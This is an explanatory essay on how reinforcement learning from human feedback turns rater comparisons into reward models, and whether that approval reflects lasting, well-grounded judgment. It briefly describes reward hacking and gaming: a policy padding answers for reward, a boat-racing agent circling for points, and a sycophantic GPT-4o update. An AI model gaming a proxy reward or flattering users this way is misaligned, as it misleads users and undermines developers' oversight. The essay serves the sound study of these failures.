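# Do reward models capture why people approve of AI outputs, and whether that approval lasts?

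## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers of chat assistants use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The people who judge, called raters, are paid annotators in most published work and ordinary users who press a feedback button in some deployed products. Developers use the raters' recorded choices, or verdicts, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would choose. The reward model then scores the assistant's outputs during training, far more of them than any team of raters could read.

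Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which looked better. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written scoring rule. Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to text in 2019 and used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions and the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

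So human judgments do carry over into behaviour, but it is harder to tell exactly what carries over. A rater approves of an answer because of certain properties it has (the grounds of the approval), and may change their mind a week later, after acting on it. The standard pipeline doesn't record the grounds or any later change of mind.

### From prompt to verdict

Developers publish little about how they collect human judgments. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process and notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The InstructGPT paper is therefore still a good place to see the whole procedure.

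OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing sample answers to prompts. GPT-3 was trained to imitate these answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model was the starting point for the later stages. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons.

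Suppose a user asks why her bread did not rise. Response A opens with a word of sympathy and correctly explains, in three tidy paragraphs, that the water was hot enough to kill the yeast. Response B wrongly blames the flour, in two sentences. A rater who bakes picks A because it identifies the yeast problem. The dataset records the prompt, the two responses and the choice of A, but not the rater's reason.

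Christiano and colleagues' database had the same form. Each entry held two clips and the contractor's choice, with the weight split evenly for a tie. They left out pairs that the contractor could not compare. Some later interfaces collected more, including an early one at Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces. It had an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, plus room for notes, but the reward model was trained only on the direction of the preference. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2, and Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that Meta dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

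A verdict is also relative, because it means only that one rater judged the winning response to be better than the particular alternative shown with it. Even if both responses are wrong, the pair still goes into training as a winner and a loser.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r, as the score for a response to a prompt. To derive scores from human judgments, developers have to assume how the two are related. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons.

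The model gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r), so that scores can take any value, and dividing through by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 73%, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A in 73 of 100 such comparisons. A gap of two points predicts 88%, and three points 95%. Scores of 4 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of 104 and 103, so a single score can't be read as a grade. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

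Training adjusts the reward model so that the actual verdicts come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

Suppose the reward model puts A one point ahead. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so choosing B leads to a larger correction. Over many similar pairs in which raters choose A 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the gap is one point. The score gap in effect records how often raters choose one sort of response over another.

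Raters also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, since people make some errors however obvious the choice. The InstructGPT loss makes no such allowance, although Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose verdicts were in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%, where guessing at random would give 50%. The reward model was thus roughly as good a guide to one rater's choice as a second rater would have been, and it probably could not have done much better on verdicts that noisy.

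The loss depends only on the two texts' scores and which text won, not on why it won. In the bread example, suppose one reward model gives a point for the correct diagnosis and another gives a point for the extra length. Both put A one point ahead and incur a loss of 0.31, so training on that pair cannot favour the first model over the second. Other pairs might separate them, such as a short correct answer that beat a long wrong one, but only if the dataset holds enough of these. Otherwise, length can become a proxy, meaning a property that accompanies the grounds in the data and is rewarded in their place.

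When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that raters therefore tended to favour answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this explanation, but it shows how a sensible reason for approving an answer, that it admits what it doesn't know, could lead a model to hedge on questions with a plain answer.

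### Training the policy, and the penalty for drifting

The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response. The reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

The reward model was trained on the kinds of text raters had seen. As the policy changes, it starts to write other kinds of text, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Developers have usually dealt with this problem by penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

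KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible responses. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours responses the starting model would seldom give. For example, if the starting model has only two answers to a prompt, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time, a policy that gives the good answer 15 times in 16 has a KL divergence of 0.46 from it, using natural logarithms. A policy that always gives the good answer has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. Developers watch the figure during a run, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT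 Forgets*.

With the penalty, the policy maximises

r(response) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model),

where β sets the price of drifting. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the penalty two purposes: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output, and it keeps the outputs close to what the reward model saw in its own training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) adds a third for tasks in which raters judged only the style of a passage. There the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so part of what they wanted from the model never passed through the verdicts.

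The choice of β strongly affects how far training amplifies raters' preferences. The ideal policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give response A or response B, and A scores one point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives A 73% of the time, which is exactly how often the reward model expects raters to choose it. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A are exp(10) to one, or about 22,000 to one. Actual training runs stop short of the ideal policy, but they can still turn a 73 to 27 split among raters into a near-certainty in the assistant, whether the raters favoured correct diagnoses or long answers.

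*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses the same formula in reverse. Every policy implies a set of rewards, so the method puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the pairs. This removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but the loss still uses only which response in each pair the rater preferred.

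### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and is common in experiments. The starting model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user or researcher sees only the highest-scoring one. The starting model's parameters don't change. Raising n optimizes more strongly against the reward model, much as lowering β does. Some developers also train on these top responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. In *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert describes this practice as among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

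Much about best-of-n can be calculated in advance. Suppose the highest-scoring of n responses is compared with one new response from the same model. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the best-of-n response wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 100. This win rate is based on the reward model's own scores and doesn't measure whether people would agree.

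*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also proves a limit on the drift. The KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting model is at most log(n) − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. In the two-answer model above, the true divergence is lower than this bound, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only if all four draws are bad, one time in 16, which gives the divergence of 0.46 already worked out. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the bound keeps increasing. For long texts, where any particular response is very improbable, the formula is close to correct so long as n is not too large. Researchers often plot output quality against KL divergence to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, so the gap between the bound and the true value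 affects how to read their graphs.

### The mix of signals in 2025 and 2026

The pipeline described so far has one source of reward, a model of human choices, but current assistants train on several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, describes reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its written specification of how its models should behave, and whether users like them. The company chooses the signals and how much weight to give each one, including human approval, and these choices shape the model's behaviour.

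Many of the other parts of the training signal involve no human rater. A language model can act as the judge. Developers give it a prompt, two responses and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a verdict in the same form as a person's, at much lower cost. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own outputs against a set of written principles. This reduces the human labelling, as the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) observes, and makes the outcome depend on how good the principles are. Developers also score outputs against rubrics, lists of criteria written in advance. They mostly keep the proportions secret, and Lambert states that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

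For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results, a program can verify the answer without a reward model. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization, in which training too hard against a reward model raises its score while the quality it stands for falls. He also reports that the KL penalty is disappearing from the training of models that work with tools over many steps; GLM-5's developers removed it, and those of Kimi K2 and K3 do not use it. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the result than when the reward is a prediction of somebody's approval. No program can check whether an explanation was clear, or whether advice to a worried person was kind and sound, so the reward for such outputs still comes from human or AI judgment. This mixture of training signals limits what a study of one human-trained reward model can establish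 about a finished assistant, because the other signals may offset that model's faults or add to them.

### Four links

There are four steps between a rater's reasons and the behaviour a developer wants, and each can fail even when the others work. For instance, a reward model might perfectly predict verdicts that raters made carelessly.

A rater's choice may not reflect the reasons they have or would give. A rater in a hurry may choose the bread answer for its tidy layout without checking the diagnosis. Even a careful rater has to combine accuracy, tone and completeness into one choice between A and B.

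A reward model trained on raters' verdicts may learn a proxy for their reasons. In this example, the rater chose A because of what it said about the yeast, but the reward model learned to score length. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs may still look fine, because in those pairs length goes together with the kind of content the rater valued.

Raters judge an answer before they can know whether they will still approve of it later. Someone rating the bread answer, for example, has not yet baked the next loaf. Ouyang and colleagues met a version of this problem early on, when they asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs. The contractors also could not see the setting in which anyone would read a response.

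Finally, a rater's approval can differ from the developer's aim. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters thought the summaries were good but researchers thought they were fairly poor. The raters had liked summaries that copied sentences from the original. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and got them to agree with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Instructions can also cause raters' approval to differ from the developer's aim. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, saying these were what it really cared about.

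## What lasting approval and its grounds are

A man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Response A is long, confident and correct: ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys, so he should ask his pharmacist about an alternative, such as paracetamol. Response B is two hesitant lines saying ibuprofen is probably fine. A rater picks A. "Her reason" could mean what caused her choice, what she would say about it, or what makes A the better answer.

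### Cause, stated reason and justification

The rater might have chosen A at any length, as long as it included the warning about the kidneys. Or she might have chosen any long, confident answer over two hesitant lines, even if it was wrong. The grounds of her verdict are the properties that led her to choose A. Finding them takes an experiment in which we change one property of A, keep the rest the same, and see whether she still chooses it. She may not be able to predict the result.

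If someone asks the rater why she chose A, she will probably say that it was more accurate. This is her stated reason, and it can be mistaken. A pharmacist can check whether A is more accurate without consulting her. If it is, its accuracy justifies choosing A, whether or not she noticed it.

If the rater is a pharmacist, the cause of her approval, her stated reason and the justification for it may well be the same. A rater without medical training can judge accuracy only by signs of it, such as a confident tone and plenty of detail, so she may choose by tone even if she cares only about accuracy. This makes it harder to say what a reward model should learn from her. A model that scores tone has learned her grounds and will predict her verdicts well, but it has missed the accuracy she was using tone to find. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as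 criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. By that definition, tone is not one of her values, even though she chose by it.

The usual statistical assumptions don't represent this difference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that much of the field models people with Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the chance that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(k × U), where U is the option's expected value to her and k measures how reliably she picks the best one. At k = 0 she chooses at random, and as k grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, with k × U as the score.

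The model accounts for occasional rater errors, mostly when the options are close in value, but not for consistent biases. If confident prose sways a rater every time, a reward model fitted to her judgments will in effect treat confident prose as something she values. Researchers could add known biases to their model of the rater, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this might leave out important ones. They would rather model how people form preferences from reasons and values.

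### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have faced a similar problem with traits that always occur together. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, discusses a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red and none of the square ones are, so only red marbles fall through. This is selection of red marbles, but selection for roundness. In biology, selection of a trait means only that individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it, while selection for the trait means that having it causes them to survive and reproduce better.

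Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued that facts about selection for a trait require either a mind that chooses or laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature has neither. Sober answered that causal facts are enough. Fodor had already granted this for the toy, because the way it works determines what would happen to a marble that nobody has put in. For example, a green round marble would fall through.

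RLHF selects answers twice, first through the rater and then through the reward model. If the reward model has learned length as a proxy for accuracy, training selects for length, and accurate answers are favored only because they tend to be long. People may not notice this until the policy writes a long, inaccurate answer and the reward model gives it a high score.

Unlike natural selection, a rater has intentions, but they don't determine what she selects for. If she means to reward accuracy but judges by tone, she selects for tone.

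When a response scores well, reinforcement learning makes the whole response more probable, including features that had no effect on the score. Over many responses, the effects on these incidental features tend to cancel out if the features appear as often in low-scoring responses as in high-scoring ones, but not if they always accompany whatever the score depends on. Training could therefore make an assistant more accurate without ever selecting for accuracy, and the assistant might lose that accuracy once it stopped correlating with what the score depends on. Nobody can tell what a reward model responds to by inspecting its billions of parameters, so researchers have to test it, usually by editing one property of a response and seeing what score it gets.

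### What an argument about meaning requires of raters

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière develop a theory of meaning in language models that relies partly on selection by raters. They ask whether the internal states of a model trained on text can be about things outside text, such as kidneys, or whether human readers supply all the meaning. They call the connection between an internal state and what it is about "referential grounding", which is different from the grounds of a verdict.

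They draw on theories that say a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if learning or selection has given it the function of doing so. Text can supply the information indirectly because the people who wrote it interacted with the world, just as most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written. But ordinary language-model training rewards predicting the next word, and success at that depends only on language. They argue that human feedback adds a standard from outside language, because raters rank outputs by explicit norms, often including truthfulness, so the reward depends partly on how things are. In their view, this gives the model the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one.

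This argument can hold even if the model is inaccurate, just as an animal may mistake every rustle for a predator and still have states whose function is to detect predators. But it depends on what raters actually reward. A later version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* restricts the claim to training in which factual accuracy is an explicit criterion, and to subjects where the training emphasised it. That restriction seems too weak, because an instruction to reward truth only shows what raters were supposed to do. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the states which help a model give true answers persist because the information they carry matters to success. In Sober's terms, this is selection for truth. If raters went by tone instead, the same process would preserve whatever states help a model sound authoritative. The argument could probably hold if raters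 recognised the truth only some of the time, since that would still be selection for truth, but the written instructions alone can't establish that they did.

InstructGPT is a difficult case for the argument because OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when it collected the training data. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that helpfulness also depends on facts about the world, since an answer helps only if it assists the user with a goal. They are right about helpfulness, but a rater who never sees what the user did next can judge only whether an answer looks likely to help.

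Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a model selected in this way depends on its raters for its connection to the world. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks. By contrast, when human ratings are the only reward, a false answer about ibuprofen has no consequence for the model unless a rater, or a reward model trained on ratings, marks it down. This may not show that the model's states lack meaning, but it does mean that the raters' blind spots limit what the training can select for.

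### Whose approval, and when

Suppose the man with the sore back does the rating himself. He reads A and presses the thumbs-up button, which records his immediate approval. His informed approval is the verdict he would give if he knew the relevant facts, such as how the two drugs interact. His approval after the consequences is the verdict he gives a month later, after trying paracetamol and having his blood pressure checked. His approval on reflection is the verdict he would reach after thinking about what he wants from such advice, including whether he would prefer an explanation or an instruction, and whether he wants it from a chatbot.

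Researchers can record the immediate and later verdicts. The fully informed and fully reflective verdicts are hypothetical, because nobody has all the relevant facts or finishes reflecting. Researchers can approximate them, for example by showing the man a pharmacist's note before he rates the answer.

A later judgment isn't necessarily better. The man sees only one outcome, and good advice sometimes turns out badly. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer, then to rate it again when a related event occurs, such as a booking confirmation arriving. They deliberately treat neither rating as the correct one.

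In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compares six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Revealed preferences are the ones people show through their behavior, and a thumbs-up is roughly one of these. Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. People sometimes want things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Finally, their preferences adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has had little may come to want little. A patient used to hurried appointments might approve of almost any answer that takes his question seriously, including response A with its facts reversed.

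### Objections to informed approval

One way to correct for ignorance is to follow informed preferences, which Gabriel describes as those a person would have if they were rational and informed. He accepts that this would avoid many errors. But nobody can observe these preferences directly, so someone has to estimate them by correcting people's actual choices, and whoever designs the correction influences the result. A defender can reply that developers already have this influence whenever they choose raters and write their instructions. A small, published correction, such as the pharmacist's note, is also much easier to criticise than a theory of what an ideally informed person would think.

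Information doesn't improve anyone's aims. Gabriel takes from David Hume the point that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any goal. A well-informed, clear-headed poisoner would approve of accurate instructions for poisoning someone. Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, answer that reason also applies to goals, so it would be irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel finds this too contested to rely on, because even those who accept it disagree about which goals reason supports. A more modest answer is to follow informed preferences within fixed limits. Those limits would rule out helping the poisoner, but they need a justification that doesn't come from anyone's preferences.

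Another problem is that information changes the person who gives the verdict. If the man learned enough pharmacology to judge response A properly, he might find its patient explanation tedious, even though it was just what he needed when he asked. One reply is to ask what the informed man would want for his earlier, uninformed self. That seems right for a drug interaction. It is less convincing when learning changes what a person cares about, or when learning the same facts in a different order would lead him to a different verdict. He might then have several informed verdicts that are equally his own, and a reward model would have no single answer to predict.

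Reflection has the same problem with order. Gabriel instead looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. People would then approve of the rules an assistant follows without having to approve of each answer.

### When approval and good grounds come apart

At least one large developer, OpenAI, has publicly promised to give more weight to approval that lasts. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, it admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It says it also wants to help users explore ideas and make decisions, an aim that goes beyond satisfaction. OpenAI presents approval partly as a goal and partly as a means, since it describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as a way to teach its models to apply the written principles in its Model Spec.

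Long-term satisfaction can rest on a mistake. Suppose the man had received response B. He takes ibuprofen for two weeks, his back improves and he feels fine. His kidney function may have declined slightly without causing symptoms. After a month he still approves of B, probably more strongly than before, because the advice seems to have worked. Approval of flattery can last in a similar way, since someone who enjoys an assistant's praise has little reason to look for evidence against it. Some users of deployed assistants have continued to approve of answers that supported false beliefs.

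A well-grounded answer can also lose approval it deserved. The man follows response A, takes paracetamol, and his back still hurts. A friend tells him she has taken ibuprofen with the same tablets for years. By the end of the month he thinks the chatbot was overcautious. The drug interaction is still real, and he changed his mind because of one friend's luck, which is a worse reason than the one he had for approving.

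Lasting approval is therefore stronger evidence that an answer was good when users were more likely to notice a bad one. In an invented example, half of all answers are correct, and after a month users still approve of 9 in 10 correct answers and 8 in 10 wrong ones. Learning that a user still approves then raises the chance that the answer was correct from 50% to only 53%. If users still approved of only 1 in 10 wrong answers, as might happen with computer code that crashes when it is wrong, the chance would rise to 90%. Lasting approval is likely to be the weakest evidence on matters that users can't check themselves, such as slow damage to health.

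### Four views of the problem

How serious these problems are depends on whether developers could fix them with better data. An optimist could argue that they can. Developers could hire pharmacists to judge medical answers, collect pairs in which the shorter answer is the correct one, and ask users for their judgments again after a month. The earlier work on summaries gives this view some support, since detailed instructions and regular feedback brought raters' choices into line with those of researchers. If the optimist is right, reward models trained on such data should no longer give higher scores for length or tone alone, even when a policy is trained to maximise those scores.

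Critics of this view expect training to exploit whatever error remains. Gabriel cites a boat-racing game in which an AI agent learned to collect a high score by circling without finishing the race. He warns that fully optimizing an almost correct stand-in for the true goal could be disastrous. The critics think better data only delays the problem, because a stronger optimizer will find smaller errors. They would be supported if reward models of every quality eventually gave rising scores to worsening outputs. If the damage shrank steadily as the data improved, that would favor the optimist.

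Both sides assume that raters have preferences to capture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this is always so, and some evidence suggests that people make up many of their preferences on the spot. An informed rater should choose fairly consistently between a correct warning and a dangerous reassurance. But if she is comparing two correct answers, one brisk and one kind, she may have no settled view of how much speed to give up for warmth. If she has to choose, she will, and the reward model will learn from her choice as if it expressed a preference she already had. Collecting more pairs like this would give a more precise estimate of how people answer when forced to choose. If the same rater gave different verdicts on the same pair, that would support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, particularly if she still did so when she had time and good instructions.

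The most radical view is that approval is the wrong target, however stable or well informed. One alternative Gabriel lists is a person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health and security. On this account, the man's kidneys matter whether or not he ever approves of the advice that protects them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another, but not as the basis for a general assistant. They also warn against treating a judgment about one norm as an overall preference. For example, a rater can judge response A more accurate and still like B better.

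This view still relies on human judgment. People have to agree on the standards and decide whether an answer meets them, and those judgments can also rest on tone or fail to last. But raters would be asked whether an answer meets the standard instead of which answer they like, and other people can check whether they got that wrong. No experiment on raters could prove that developers ought to make this change, but the case for it would be stronger if people often kept approving of answers that had harmed them.

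## What mathematical results show about learning from comparisons

In theory, better data could recover the scores behind raters' choices. Suppose raters choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, see everything that matters about each output, and compare every possible pair often enough to reveal their exact choice frequencies. Each frequency then corresponds to one gap between two scores. For example, if raters choose one output over another 73% of the time, its score is one point higher. These gaps determine every score except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the result behind this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They and others have also worked out what happens when its conditions fail and, in some cases, how to correct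 the resulting errors.

### Rewards that fit the same comparisons

Skalse and colleagues study an agent that moves through an environment and earns a reward at each step, like the simulated robots in the earliest work on human feedback. A reward function is only partially identifiable if even unlimited data could not distinguish it from some other reward functions. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the developer only wants the best policy and every reward function that fits the data leads to the same one.

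How fully comparisons determine the reward depends on what raters compare. If they compare stretches of behaviour of any length, with Bradley-Terry noise, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only whole runs from the start, the data also fit rewards that have been shifted between earlier and later steps, as long as the totals for all runs change by the same amount. Such shifts don't change which policy is best.

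A rater who never makes mistakes reveals less about her preferences than one who sometimes does. She picks the better output whether it is slightly or vastly better, so her choices show only how she orders the outputs. If she ranks a brilliant answer above a plain one, and the plain one above a harmful one, scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit her ranking, but so do 3, 2 and 0. A policy with an even chance of giving the brilliant or the harmful answer averages 1.5, which beats the plain answer under the first set of scores and loses to it under the second. A noisy rater's mistakes reveal the distances between the options, but only if the noise has the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues think real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

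Their guarantee also covers every possible comparison, whereas raters see only answers that some model wrote. Suppose every accurate answer in a dataset is long and every inaccurate one is short. The raters care only about accuracy and choose the accurate answer 73% of the time. The reward model has two weights, one for accuracy and one for length, so a long, accurate answer scores the sum of the weights and a short, inaccurate answer scores zero. Any two weights that add to 1 fit the data perfectly, but different choices of weights give different predictions for a new kind of pair.

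| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted share choosing long and accurate over short and inaccurate | Predicted share choosing short and accurate over long and inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 99% |

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain this statistically. Training a reward model of this simple kind amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, so comparisons can only determine combinations of weights that affect the difference in reward between the answers. Here accuracy and length always differ together, so a million more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum of their weights more precise but would not show how to divide that sum between them.

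The training algorithm therefore determines the weights. If both start at zero, ordinary gradient training raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. The resulting reward model predicts the raters' verdicts as well as any model could, but it gives a short correct answer and a long wrong one the same score. A policy trained on it could also gain half a point by padding a short answer.

Broader data can fix this. If the developer adds pairs that set a short, accurate answer against a long, inaccurate one, and raters choose the accurate answer 73% of the time, the accuracy weight minus the length weight must be 1. Since the two weights also add up to 1, the accuracy weight is 1 and the length weight is 0. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: if each of two data sources resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. They also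 find that most sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. For an assistant, the developer would have to think of length, tone, layout and whatever else might accompany accuracy.

A reward that works in one environment can also fail in another. Comparisons provide no information about steps that were impossible during data collection, so a reward learned from them isn't guaranteed to work once those steps become possible. Data that reveal only an action's average value, such as expert demonstrations, are even less reliable. Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 10 half the time and to one worth −10 the other half. Its average value is zero, the same as that of an action whose outcomes are both worth zero. If the good outcome occurs nine times in ten in the new environment, the first action's average rises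 to 8 while the second's stays at zero, and no one could have predicted this from the old data. A related change occurs when training leads a language model to write answers unlike any that raters have compared.

### Mixed judgments and the Borda count

Raters also disagree, and the data usually don't record why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's verdict but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions she followed.

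Suppose 60% of judgments favour response A by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% favour response B by 5 units. If the less favoured response counts as zero each time, A's average benefit is 0.6 and B's is 2.0. But the dataset records only that A won 60% of the comparisons. The reward model fits this best by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap if the minority favoured B by 500 units. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy for this reward model would give A about 98% of the time.

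With more than two options, the learned scores rank them by Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data with every pair equally common, and for a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score. At the best fit, the wins the formula predicts for an option, summed over all its opponents, must match its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the option with more wins gets the higher score. The proof also includes a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. This penalty slightly changes the balance between predicted and actual wins, but not the ranking.

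The ranking of two options can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C last, while 40% rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, which gives it a Borda count of 0.6. B wins 40% of the time against A but always beats C, so its count is 0.7. A reward model trained on all three pairs puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A. Trained on A and B alone, with the raters' preferences unchanged, it puts A 0.41 points ahead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to choose an option that beats every other one as a known fault of Borda-like aggregation in RLHF. It also says the comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast range of related outputs and changes as developers collect data.

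Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. Averaging the benefits across users would favour mentioning the grants, but averages give a lot of influence to people with the most extreme preferences, and the paper warns that catering to them could be dangerous. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, since ranking a strong rival to their favourite last lowers its score more than an honest ranking would.

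The hidden context may be the date. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention raters whose preferences depend on the day of the week or the month of the year. The 60% and 40% in the example could also come from the same people at two different times. Suppose they slightly prefer a flattering answer just after reading it, but a month later strongly prefer a frank one that saved them from a mistake. If the developer pools 60 early verdicts with 40 late ones and drops the dates, the flattering answer wins. If the developer collects only early verdicts, as is usual, the later view isn't counted. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem for developers who collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

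Disagreement doesn't always distort the result. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit under mild conditions. Random distraction might fit this description, but low-income students' need for one particular kind of information does not. No method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because a 5-unit and a half-unit preference can produce identical choices. Developers can also ask raters how much each option is worth to them. Fitting those numbers by least squares recovers the average, and B would score 2.0 against 0.6, but this requires one rater's five units to mean the same as another's.

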